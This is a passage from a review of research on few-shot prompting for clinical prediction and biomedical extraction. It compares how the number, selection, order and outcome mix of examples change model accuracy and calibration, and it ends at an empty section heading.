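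Formatting failures are a less likely explanation for the best models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68.6 zero-shot on classification and 84.7 on sentence inference, but only 45.0 on named items and 30.5 on events. Extraction had more room to improve, and Wu and colleagues report that examples helped it substantially. They suggest that the examples clarified definitions and criteria. For instance, annotators have to decide whether to include "mild" when they mark "mild chest pain", and medical knowledge doesn't settle that. Scores on assigning billing codes stayed around 15 even with examples, since five cases can't convey a system of thousands of codes. Question answering and summarisation stayed around 20.

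They don't divide the overall gain among the task types, but these results suggest that it came mainly from extraction, with less from classification. The gain is useful to anyone who wants to pull facts out of notes in a fixed form, because they can't use an answer in the wrong form or under the wrong definition. But it is poor evidence for clinical prediction, because only a handful of the 87 tasks involve predicting future outcomes, such as death and length of stay in MIMIC-III, an older release of MIMIC. Those tasks are scored by accuracy, which a model can raise on a rare outcome by predicting it less often. When Zhan and colleagues looked at ranking instead, examples made it worse.

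Part of the gap between exam scores and performance on clinical tasks comes from the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on US licensing questions but 44.2 on BRIDGE with no examples in the prompt. Adding five random examples raised its BRIDGE score by seven points. *Evaluating AI Performance for Everyday Patient Care*, an account of the project by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, attributes this kind of gap to a weak grasp of clinical language.

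Labelled examples can improve ranking when the answer is in the text. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026, *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*) had models screen research articles for 15 literature reviews of drug classes. Few of the articles belonged in the reviews, so they measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks the relevant articles near the top. Their best set-ups averaged just over 0.4 without examples and nearly 0.5 with them. After training on the labelled articles, a naive Bayes classifier, a decades-old method that counts words, also reached 0.5, and a tuned random forest reached 0.55. A team with enough labels to choose examples from may have enough to train a much cheaper model.

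### Two examples on five tasks

An earlier and much smaller study is often a better guide to a single task than the BRIDGE average. Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models*, compared several zero-shot prompts with a prompt that had two examples. They used three models of the time, on four tasks with clinical notes and one with research abstracts. Accuracy with the plainest zero-shot prompt and with two examples was:

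| Task | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of an abbreviation | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.76 → 0.67 | 0.88 → 0.78 |
| Treatments named in research abstracts | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| Which earlier word a phrase refers to | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.68 |
| Whether the patient is taking a drug | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.42 |
| Dose, frequency and route of a drug | 0.88 → 0.96 | 0.68 → 0.88 | 0.60 → 0.60 |

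Prompts with two examples scored higher than the plain prompt in only five of the fifteen comparisons and lower in nine, although the paper describes examples as helping on every task except the first and the last. The examples lowered accuracy for all three models on abbreviations and on whether the patient was taking a drug, both of which have a short list of possible answers. They helped most clearly on dose, frequency and route, where the model has to produce a structured list. This fits the BRIDGE results, in which examples improved extraction a lot.

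Written rules sometimes worked better than examples. GPT-3.5 scored 0.96 on abbreviations when the prompt spelled out rules for expanding them, and 0.82 when it gave examples. "CR" can mean cardiac resuscitation or computed radiography depending on the sentence, and two solved cases for other abbreviations don't help much in deciding which is meant.

These results are uncertain because the abbreviation test used only 55 notes, so GPT-3.5's fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is a difference of about three notes. The team also used Gemini through Google's consumer app, and all three models are long out of date. The study is still useful mainly as a warning that examples can hurt performance on tasks where the answer is a simple choice.

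### From five examples to 160

BRIDGE used five examples throughout, so it can't show whether two would have worked as well or whether twenty would have worked better. The two studies below varied the number of examples, but neither used clinical notes.

Khalid, Wölker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, came closest. Their models read 994 PubMed abstracts and decided whether each one linked a given pathogen to a given disease, for research on illnesses that outlast an infection, such as long COVID. Balanced accuracy with no examples, three and six was:

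| Model | None | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Most general models got worse with examples, while the two larger reasoning models shown here got better, which is nearly the reverse of BRIDGE. This may be partly because the examples added little useful information. The zero-shot prompt already specified the answer format, and Mistral-Small followed it on every abstract. The labelling rule was also unclear. A second person who labelled 200 of the abstracts agreed with the first on only 75%, and six examples can't convey a rule that the labellers don't agree on. Instead, the examples made some models more likely to report a link where there was none. Llama-3.1-70B correctly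 rejected 56% of the unrelated abstracts without examples and 31% with six.

The examples may have helped the reasoning models partly by triggering reasoning, and less through their content than it seems. QwQ-32B took 0.3 seconds per abstract zero-shot, which leaves little time to reason, and 14.9 seconds with six examples. This is only a guess, since Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, slowed down almost as sharply and got worse. Khalid and colleagues also tried just one set of examples and didn't control for their quality.

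Tang and colleagues tested the widest range of example counts, from 0 to 160, in a software engineering study. Seven models sorted sentences from software specifications by whether they describe what a program must do or how well it must do it. On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two small open models performed best with about 5 to 20 examples, then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral-7B kept improving. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse from the start. Tang and colleagues call the decline "over-prompting".

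The best number of examples also depended on the labels. When they relabelled the smaller dataset with nine broad categories from a current international standard, every model performed best with fewer examples than it had needed for the original twelve. They think the new categories were closer to what the models had learned in training. By the same reasoning, a standard clinical definition, such as a published staging system, should need fewer examples than a hospital's own rule about paused drugs. For tasks with a long list of labels, however, Tang and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models that accept long prompts kept improving with hundreds of examples.

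### What long prompts cost

The number of examples seems to matter in itself, at least for smaller models. Prompt length alone can't explain the decline that Tang and colleagues saw, because the sentences in their larger dataset average about 15 words. Even 160 examples add only about 2,400 words, roughly the length of one long discharge summary.

Length becomes a problem much sooner with clinical examples. Adding five discharge summaries made Zhan and colleagues' prompt about six times as long, so for 10,000 patients the model would have to process 160 million tokens instead of 27 million. Longer prompts are also slower. Mistral-Small's time per abstract rose from 0.2 seconds to 0.56 with three examples and 1.12 with six. Khalid and colleagues couldn't give examples to the medical models because those models accept only short prompts. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) also found that models use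 information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in between.

Extraction prompts can easily avoid most of this because an example doesn't have to be a whole record. A five-line medication list with its labels shows how a hospital handles paused drugs, and twenty such lists are still shorter than one discharge summary. Prediction examples are harder to shorten because the outcome may depend on anything in the record, so cutting one down means deciding in advance which parts matter.

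## Is it better to pick examples that resemble the case than to pick them at random?

A hospital may have thousands of labelled notes but be able to fit only five in a prompt. For extraction, the five notes most similar to the case have usually worked better than five random ones. There is less evidence for diagnosis. In the best-controlled study, on detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, similar examples did worse than random ones more often than they did better.

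### How similarity selection works

Liu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method of picking similar examples in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021). They tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, on judging film reviews. Its accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets of examples, so they looked for a better way to choose examples. In their method, an encoder turns the labelled cases and the new one into embeddings, and a program copies the k most similar cases, with their answers, into the prompt. Medprompt later used a version of this method to find the nearest exam questions.

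Finding similar examples with embeddings requires choosing which text to embed. When a 3,000-token discharge summary becomes a single embedding, one line about a paused blood thinner barely affects it. For a question about blood thinners, it would make more sense to embed only the medication list.

The simplest encoder, TF-IDF, counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. It doesn't match "heart attack" with its synonym "myocardial infarction", but a neural encoder trained on large amounts of text usually does.

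The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). Medprompt uses a distance equal to 1 minus the cosine. A simple encoder writes 1 for each word in the text and 0 for every other word. Then a · b is the number of words the two texts share, and |a| is the square root of the number of words in the first text. Suppose the question is again whether the patient went home on a blood thinner, and the new case reads "Atrial fibrillation. Apixaban stopped. Home."

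| Labelled case | Answer | Words shared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation. Apixaban continued. Home. | Yes | 4 | 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.80 |
| Deep vein thrombosis. Warfarin stopped. Home. | No | 2 | 2 / (√5 × √6) = 0.37 |

The program picks the first case, although that case's answer is the opposite of the correct one. A stronger model will detect the change from "continued" to "stopped", but a weaker one may copy the "Yes".

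Some researchers use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two embeddings. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so both measures give the same neighbours, but otherwise the neighbours can differ.

The best number of examples depends on the task and on how much text fits in the prompt. Liu and colleagues used 64 for short factual questions but only three for film reviews, where more didn't help. On the factual questions, scores with similar examples rose as the pool to choose from grew from 1,000 to 70,000 questions, while scores with random examples hardly changed. A hospital with a hundred labelled notes may not have a close match for most patients.

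### Similar topics, different answers

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 28.6% correctly with random examples and 41.6% with examples similar to the test question. Part of this gain probably came from facts in the examples. One test question asked which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan were modelled on, and the program that selected examples retrieved an almost identical question with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". In clinical prediction, one patient's record seldom reveals the answer for another.

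Classifying film reviews is closer to clinical classification. Liu and colleagues tested how well the neighbours' labels alone predicted a review's sentiment by using the majority label among the most similar reviews, without GPT-3. This was right 50.2% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The encoder had presumably matched reviews on features such as subject matter, which is a poor guide to whether the reviewer liked the film. After further training on labelled reviews, the same encoder found neighbours whose majority label was right 92.5% of the time.

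GPT-3 scored 92.0% with the uninformative neighbours and 88.0% with random examples, so it can't have been simply copying the neighbours' labels. But similar examples don't always help. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 57.5% with neighbours from the general-purpose encoder and 59.2% with random examples.

One remedy is to train the encoder on whatever determines the answer. *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (2026) proposes this for a task in which the model names the relation between two terms in a clinical sentence. For instance, the relation between "urinalysis" and "trace glucose" is that a test revealed a medical problem. A sentence about a chest X-ray that showed a nodule could be a better example here than another sentence about urine.

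### Where similar examples win

Similarity selection has its best results in finding names in medical text. In this task, the words that make two sentences similar are often the words the model has to label. Ge, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition*, tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on five datasets, with four ways of finding similar examples. For comparison, they ran prompts with random examples, averaged over four draws. The table shows GPT-4's F1, out of 100, for TF-IDF and for SBERT, a neural encoder that compares sentences by meaning:

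| Dataset | 5 random | 5 by TF-IDF | 5 by SBERT | 20 random | 20 by TF-IDF | 20 by SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (clinical notes) | 63.6 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 71.0 | 77.7 | 75.1 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 78.0 | 85.9 | 83.4 | 81.2 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| NCBI-Disease (research abstracts) | 46.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 52.0 | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| Med-Mentions (medical concepts) | 37.5 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 41.3 | 39.4 |
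| Reddit-Impacts (posts about opioid use) | 27.6 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 38.4 | 38.2 |

On the first three datasets, five similar examples beat twenty random ones, with a much shorter prompt. The gain was small on Med-Mentions. Choosing examples by word counts worked about as well as choosing them with neural encoders, except on Reddit posts, where people describe the same thing in many different ways, when the prompt had five examples.

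Averaged over both models and all datasets, the gain from picking examples with TF-IDF instead of at random fell from 7.3 points with five examples to 4.0 with twenty. Ge and colleagues point out that twenty random examples are already varied. Llama 3 was less consistent than GPT-4. On MIMIC-III with ten examples, Llama 3 scored 55.6 with TF-IDF and 63.8 with random examples.

Xi, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, tested selection more closely on one collection, with GPT-4o. They had 729 labelled documents about rare diseases to choose from and 208 to test on. The prompt stayed the same while they varied how they chose the examples and how many they used, from 1 to 16. The F1 scores below are out of 1:

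| What to find | Mentions in test set | Best zero-shot | Best with examples | Where gains levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 1,088 | 0.702 | 0.776 | about 8 examples |
| Other diseases | 471 | 0.314 | 0.518 | 4 to 8 examples |
| Signs | 1,061 | 0.392 | 0.478 | about 8 examples |
| Symptoms | 53 | 0.230 | 0.223 | no gain |

For rare diseases, prompting with as few as two examples similar to the case beat zero-shot prompting, while adding more random examples did not steadily improve results. For other diseases, prompting with random examples scored only slightly above zero-shot.

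The big gain on other diseases probably comes from examples showing the labelling rules. In a text about May-Hegglin anomaly, the correct answer includes "blood platelet disorder" but leaves out the anomaly itself, which counts as a rare disease. An example makes that rule easy to see. The rule for symptoms is harder to pick up. Where a text lists vomiting, refusal to eat, lethargy and coma, only refusal to eat and lethargy count as symptoms, because an observer can see the other two. GPT-4o listed far too many symptoms, and only about one in seven was correct.

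These scores are somewhat inflated because Xi and colleagues chose the best settings using the test documents themselves. Using the same 729 labeled documents to train a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, worked better than using them as examples. The trained model scored 0.837 on rare diseases and 0.702 on other diseases.

Similar examples may matter more when there are many possible answers, because a few random ones are unlikely to include the right category. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit online promotions, similar examples beat random ones at almost every k (the number of examples in the prompt), and the gap was wider with many categories than with two.

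### Near-duplicates and diversity

The k most similar cases may also be very similar to each other, and in clinical data they may even come from the same patient. MIMIC-IV-Note has about 2.3 discharge summaries per patient, so the closest match to a summary could easily be one from the same patient's previous stay. Five summaries of one patient's heart failure take up space in the prompt but teach the model little more than one would.

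Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning*, give an example from a task of finding chemical and gene names. An earlier selection method filled two of its three places with sentences about the same cell-signalling pathway, and three of the names to find were identical. Their own method, Dual-Div, replaced one of them with a sentence about a different enzyme. It scores a set of examples S with this formula:

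score(S) = coverage(S) + λ × diversity(S)

To calculate coverage, the program adds up each pool case's similarity to its closest example in S. The total is high when every kind of case has a similar example in S. Diversity is the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the chosen examples. For two examples with similarity w, the determinant is 1 − w², so diversity is ln(0.96), or −0.04, when w is 0.2 and ln(0.0975), or −2.33, when w is 0.95. For exact copies it falls to minus infinity. The setting λ controls how heavily the program penalises similarity between the chosen examples.

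Dual-Div uses this score to cut the pool to 100 varied candidates, then scores those against the test cases and keeps three. Wang and colleagues measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each category and gives rare and common categories equal weight. For finding names, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.603 with the earlier method, which used coverage alone, and 0.639 with Dual-Div. Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 0.707 to 0.712. Most of the benefit came from making the 100 candidates diverse. Going from five examples to ten brought little or no improvement.

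The evidence for the method is weaker on classifying sentences by whether they give health advice. Llama scored 0.295 with Dual-Div, almost the same as the score of about 0.289 it would get by always answering "no advice". Wang and colleagues also first trained both models briefly on each task, so the results may not carry over to models without that training.

The value of one example depends on the others, so several methods cited in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) evaluate the set of examples as a whole.

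### Choosing examples by their effect

*Delta-KNN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how each example affects the model's answers, whereas similarity and diversity describe only the examples themselves. The task was to detect Alzheimer's disease from a transcript of someone describing the Cookie Theft picture, a standard test drawing.

Everyone in the study describes the same scene, so embeddings may mostly reflect which parts of it a person mentioned. The signs of disease lie more in features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, so two people who both mention the stool and the cookie jar can have different diagnoses.

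Delta-KNN starts with labelled transcripts. The model diagnoses each person j without an example and states a probability, then does so again with another labelled person i as the only example. The delta score is the change in the probability of the correct diagnosis:

delta(i, j) = P(correct for j, with example i) − P(correct for j, no example)

For a new person, the program finds the k labelled people whose transcripts are most similar, and looks up which examples helped the model most on them. With two neighbours and two possible examples, the invented probabilities might be:

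| | No example | With example A | With example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 (+0.30) | 0.50 (+0.10) |
| Neighbour 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 (−0.05) | 0.80 (+0.20) |
| Average gain | | +0.125 | +0.15 |

The program picks B even if B's transcript looks nothing like the new person's. Similarity selection would instead have shown the model the two neighbours.

Li and colleagues used 13 neighbours and four examples, two from people with the disease and two from people without it. They tested the method on 48 people from a public dataset called ADReSS and on 130 from a memory clinic study called Canary, about half of them patients in each case. The results with Llama-3.1-8B were:

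| Examples in the prompt | ADReSS accuracy | ADReSS sensitivity | ADReSS specificity | Canary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 100% | 15.3% | 73.3% |
| Random | 75.7% | 93.1% | 58.3% | 73.1% |
| Most similar | 70.1% | 91.7% | 48.6% | 71.0% |
| Delta-KNN | 80.5% | 70.8% | 86.1% | 78.5% |

Similar examples did worse than random ones on both datasets, but each gap amounts to fewer than three people. With each of two other small models, similar examples did better than random ones on one dataset and worse on the other, so they did worse in four of six comparisons. Delta-KNN beat random examples in all six.

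On ADReSS, though, Delta-KNN missed about 7 of the 24 patients, while random examples missed fewer than 2. Its higher accuracy came from raising fewer false alarms, which matters less in a screening test than missing patients. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, did improve, from 0.815 to 0.858. But when the prompt left out the background on the disease and the task, random examples did just as well, at 70.1% compared with 69.8% for Delta-KNN. On Canary, Li and colleagues appear to have chosen the number of neighbours by testing on the same 130 people, which would inflate the result.

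The method also needs far more prompts as the pool grows. With 108 labelled people there are 11,556 pairs, or about 35,000 prompts if each pair is run three times. With 10,000 people there would be about 100 million pairs. The delta scores come from prompts with a single example, so they can't show whether two good examples contain the same information.

In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to judge examples by their results that takes less computation. Their method draws random sets of examples and uses a small trained model to predict whether each set will work for the case, stopping at the first set it predicts will work. It beat the best trained selection methods by up to 3.4% on general classification tasks, but they didn't test it on clinical ones.

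### Seizures and stiff arteries

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, asked models to use a short description, such as "version to the right", to identify which of seven brain regions a seizure began in. The 1,268 descriptions came from published surgical cases. For each one, TF-IDF retrieved the three most similar labelled descriptions.

Six of seven open models scored higher with retrieved examples than with three handwritten ones. Mistral-7B's weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each region according to how common it is, rose from 43.0 to 53.6. But the handwritten examples were invented and the same for every case. The gain could come from using real cases, from their similarity to the new one, or from both, and Yuan and colleagues say their design can't separate these effects.

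They also repeated the check that Liu and colleagues ran on film reviews, letting the retrieved cases vote without a language model. The vote scored 55.7, while the best of the seven models scored 55.1 with the same kind of examples in the prompt.

Even that score was inflated, because 471 of the 1,268 descriptions had the same text as at least one other. A program could therefore retrieve a copy of the test case with its answer attached. When Yuan and colleagues kept identical texts together, so that none could serve as an example for its own copy, the vote's score fell to 50.4. Keeping all cases from the same publication together lowered it to 49.0. Answering "temporal lobe" every time would score 39.7. Some identical descriptions had different answers, so no measure of text similarity could have picked the right example every time.

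A different fix for health records in table form is to drop irrelevant information before looking for neighbours. Hibiki Murase and colleagues tried this in *Enhancing atherosclerosis risk prediction with strategic feature and case selections* (2025), presented at the European Society of Cardiology's annual congress. They had 117,709 records from annual health check-ups, each with 96 measurements, and tried to predict whether a patient's score on an index of arterial stiffness was above 8.0.

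The program first ranked the measurements by mutual information, which captures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another. It kept the measurements that said most about stiffness and searched for similar patients using only those. Murase and colleagues compared three measures of similarity:

- Euclidean distance between the patients' measurements.
- Cosine similarity between embeddings of the records, as in the GPT-3 work.
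- Mahalanobis distance, a version of Euclidean distance that can give some measurements more weight than others. They learned the weights from labelled patients, so that patients with the same answer ended up close together.

Euclidean distance, the simplest of these measures, gave the highest F1. The full method raised F1 by about 2% over both random examples and no examples. With 1,000 patients in the test set, that gain is not much larger than chance variation. The model, Llama 3 8B, had also received extra training, which may have reduced the benefit of the examples.

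### Which studies had a fair control

To show that similarity itself helps, a study needs to compare similar examples with the same number of random ones from the same pool, in otherwise identical prompts. Comparing similar examples with a zero-shot prompt does not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of having any examples.

| Study | Task | Random examples as control? | Test set | Similar against random |
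|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Film reviews | Yes, five draws | 25,000 reviews | Better |
| Ge and colleagues | Names in medical text | Yes, four draws | Five datasets | Better with GPT-4, mixed with Llama 3 |
| Xi and colleagues | Rare diseases and their signs | Yes | 208 documents | Better |
| Li and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease | Yes | 48 and 130 people | Worse in four of six comparisons |
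| Murase and colleagues | Arterial stiffness | Yes | 1,000 people | Better by about 2% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Start of a seizure | No | 1,268 descriptions | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Three biomedical text tasks | No, a random pool and then the most similar | 5,761 cases in one task | Not tested |

The evidence that similar examples help with extraction is fairly strong, since it comes from several datasets with thousands of labelled names. For diagnosis, only the Alzheimer's and artery studies had the right control, and their results conflict.

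These studies used small or old models, and selection may matter less for stronger ones. In *Meta-Sel*, Wang (2026) compared twelve ways of selecting examples for sorting users' requests and found that a trained method helped smaller models most. When Microsoft tested o1-preview on six medical exams, similar examples beat random ones on four and did worse on two, never by more than 1.2 points.

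## Do the order and the outcomes of the examples change the answer?

The few-shot prompt for the invented cancer patient showed a survivor first and a death second. Putting the death first, or using two deaths, would add no information about the patient but could change the model's answer. In 2021, reordering four examples could move a model's accuracy from chance to near its best. With more recent models, reordering usually changes accuracy by a few points. For clinical prediction, the mix of outcomes is a bigger concern than the order, because it can raise or lower every patient's predicted risk.

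### Two findings from 2021

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label others. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%, depending on the order of the four examples.

They traced much of the swing to the model's tendency to favour the answer that appeared most often among the examples and the one that appeared last. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, so the last example outweighed the other three. The model also favoured words that are common in its training text, whatever the examples were. When it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

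Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, isolated the effect of order by testing prompts with two positive and two negative reviews in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave accuracy above 85% and others about 50%, usually because the model gave nearly every review the same label. They found no order that worked well in general. One that scored 88.7% with a GPT-2 model scored 51.6% with the next size down. The largest GPT-3's accuracy varied little across orders on film reviews (standard deviation 0.6 points), but much more on telling subjective sentences from objective ones (7.3 points).

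### Correcting the lean with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction. After the same examples, the program replaces the new case with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each answer. Any preference at that point must come from the prompt or from the model's training. The program then divides each answer's probability for the real case by its probability for the empty input, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

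corrected P(death) = [P(death) / P₀(death)] / [P(death) / P₀(death) + P(survival) / P₀(survival)]

Here P₀ is the probability for the empty input. Suppose the model gives death 0.7 for the empty input and 0.6 for the patient:

(0.6 / 0.7) / (0.6 / 0.7 + 0.4 / 0.3) = 0.857 / 2.190 = 0.39

Her score of 0.6 is lower than the score the model gives when the prompt contains no patient, so her record counts as evidence for survival, even though 0.6 alone looks like a prediction of death.

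With two possible answers, the correction is equivalent to moving the threshold. The corrected score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the original exceeds 0.7. If every patient gets the same examples, the correction doesn't change their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

The paper's title is misleading for clinical readers because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the method doesn't make predicted risks match observed frequencies. It sets the risk of death for an empty record at 50%. If 16.1% of patients die, as in Zhan and colleagues' cancer cohort, that risk should be 16.1%. A simple extension of the formula, multiplying the two ratios by 0.161 and 0.839 before rescaling, turns the 0.39 into 0.11.

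Lu and colleagues found that the correction raised accuracy a lot, but accuracy still varied widely with the order of the examples. The correction also requires the probabilities the model assigns to the answer words, and it can't do much after chain-of-thought, when those probabilities are close to 0 or 1 for every patient.

### Reordering clinical examples

Li and colleagues ran the 24-order test on Alzheimer's detection, again with Llama-3.1-8B and four balanced examples. The table gives the accuracy of the worst, average and best order for random examples, similar examples and Delta-KNN, their method of choosing examples by measured effect:

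| Examples | ADReSS worst | ADReSS average | ADReSS best | Canary worst | Canary average | Canary best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.8% | 75.0% | 81.2% | 66.9% | 71.0% | 75.4% |
| Most similar | 66.7% | 71.9% | 77.1% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 73.1% |
| Delta-KNN | 76.0% | 80.9% | 83.3% | 75.3% | 78.1% | 79.2% |

With random examples on ADReSS, the model classified six more of the 48 people correctly using the best order than using the worst. On average, random examples beat similar ones by only 3.1 points, so a study that tried one order of each could have found either ahead. Delta-KNN's advantage is less likely to depend on order, since even its worst order beat the average for random examples on both datasets. The best order may not be worth reusing, because some of the 24 orders tested on 48 people will do well by luck.

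With one transcript in the prompt, most selection methods scored far below zero-shot, and on Canary they needed at least four transcripts to beat it. Li and colleagues suspect that the model leans towards the only label it has seen, either "patient" or "healthy". Zhao and colleagues saw the same effect in GPT-3, which often repeated the label of its only example. Its accuracy on the 14 topics fell from 36.0% with no example to 25.9% with one. The label can't be the whole explanation, however, because a single example chosen by Delta-KNN did beat zero-shot.

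Wang and colleagues, who developed the Dual-Div method for choosing varied examples, tried all six orders of three examples on their biomedical tasks. For finding chemical and gene names and classifying health advice, Dual-Div's scores varied less with order than those of the methods they compared it with. For drug interactions, its scores varied much more than those of the earlier method that ignored diversity, but its average was higher. Changing the encoder that picked the examples reduced this variation. These results are also limited because the models had extra training on each task.

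### How the mix of outcomes moves the predictions

The clearest medical test of the mix of outcomes among the examples used images. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) asked commercial models whether a skin lesion was malignant and whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung. They kept the number of examples constant and changed only how many were positive. As the share of positive examples rose, the share of test images that the models called positive rose in nearly a straight line, except for two chest X-ray results from prompts in which every example was positive.

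The models also picked up different rates for different groups of patients from the examples. When the examples made cancer look more common in one skin-tone group, the models predicted it more often in that group, with gaps of up to 30 percentage points. On X-rays, the largest gap between men and women was about 10 points. The models could recognise skin tone from a photograph far better than sex from an X-ray, which may explain the difference. Equal rates didn't always prevent a gap. GPT-4o showed little bias zero-shot, but as Xu and colleagues added balanced examples, it came to predict cancer about 10 points more often in patients with dark skin.

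They advise matching the examples to the real base rate, both overall and within each group. A short prompt can't do this well. With a 16.1% death rate, the closest match is one death among six patients, and those six have to represent every age, sex and type of cancer.

A prompt with many examples can match the outcome's base rate and still make the model overconfident. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) tested clinical risk prediction with 20 to 50 examples, drawn at random to preserve the base rate of death, and found that they made the model extremely overconfident about some patients. The paper measured this with log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For a patient who survives, a predicted risk of 50% gives a log-loss of 0.69 and a predicted risk of 95% gives 3.00. Most of the loss added by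 the examples came from patients who were severely ill on arrival and lived, because the model had predicted that they would almost certainly die.

Too many examples of one answer may also change a model's answers more than too many of the other. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. On one dataset, human judges accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted 58.0% when one of its four examples was a Yes, about 55% when two were, and 86.0% when three were. They attribute this to the model's existing lean towards Yes, which extra Yes examples increased and extra No examples only cancelled. The evidence is weak because they tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with mostly Yes examples also had a different mix of question types. If the same holds for prognosis,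 a model that already overestimates deaths would change its predictions more when given extra examples of patients who died than extra examples of survivors.

### When every example is a death

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, studied 435 intensive-care patients with spontaneous bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died in hospital. They gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 values from each patient's admission, such as pupil size and coma score, and asked for a probability of death. They tried zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought, and combined few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts. They used only patients who had died as examples, to keep the prompt short while showing typical high-risk cases.

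The table includes a conventional model that they had trained on 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals. Sensitivity and specificity are for a threshold of 0.5, and the last column gives the threshold that best balanced the two:

| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.874 | 0.965 | 0.560 | 0.86 |
| Few-shot, deaths only | 0.861 | 0.988 | 0.380 | 0.86 |
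| Chain-of-thought | 0.868 | 0.895 | 0.649 | 0.88 |
| Few-shot, deaths only, with chain-of-thought | 0.864 | 0.895 | 0.671 | 0.74 |
| Trained model | 0.913 | 0.581 | 0.951 | 0.16 |

The zero-shot prompt flagged about 237 patients and the few-shot prompt about 301. Of the additional 64, two died and 62 survived.

Kuo and colleagues didn't analyse calibration, and they caution against treating their results as direct evidence of miscalibration. The counts still give a minimum for the average prediction. Because 237 of 435 patients had a score of at least 0.5, the average score was at least 0.27, even if everyone else scored zero. With the few-shot prompt, it was at least 0.35. The actual death rate was 0.20, so both prompts overestimated risk for the group as a whole.

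The prompts ranked patients about equally well. The four AUROCs lie within 0.013 of each other, each with a margin of error of about 0.04. At its own balanced threshold, every prompt was 75% to 76% accurate. The balanced threshold was 0.86 both with and without the examples, so the examples seem to have raised mainly the scores of survivors who would otherwise have scored below 0.5, rather than all scores. A correction based on an empty input scales every patient's odds by the same factor, so it might not have undone this.

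The study is good evidence that a prompt with only death examples can produce many more false alarms without improving the ranking of patients. It can't show that examples in general do this, because the few-shot prompt both added examples and used only patients who had died. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Separating the two effects would take prompts with a realistic mix of outcomes, and ideally one with only survivors. An all-death prompt may also behave differently from one that is only unbalanced, as the all-positive X-ray prompts did.

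Another weakness is that they ran each prompt only once, with all 435 patients in a single message. The model therefore had the other patients' records in its context when it scored each patient, and a second run might have given different scores.

### Are newer and larger models steadier?

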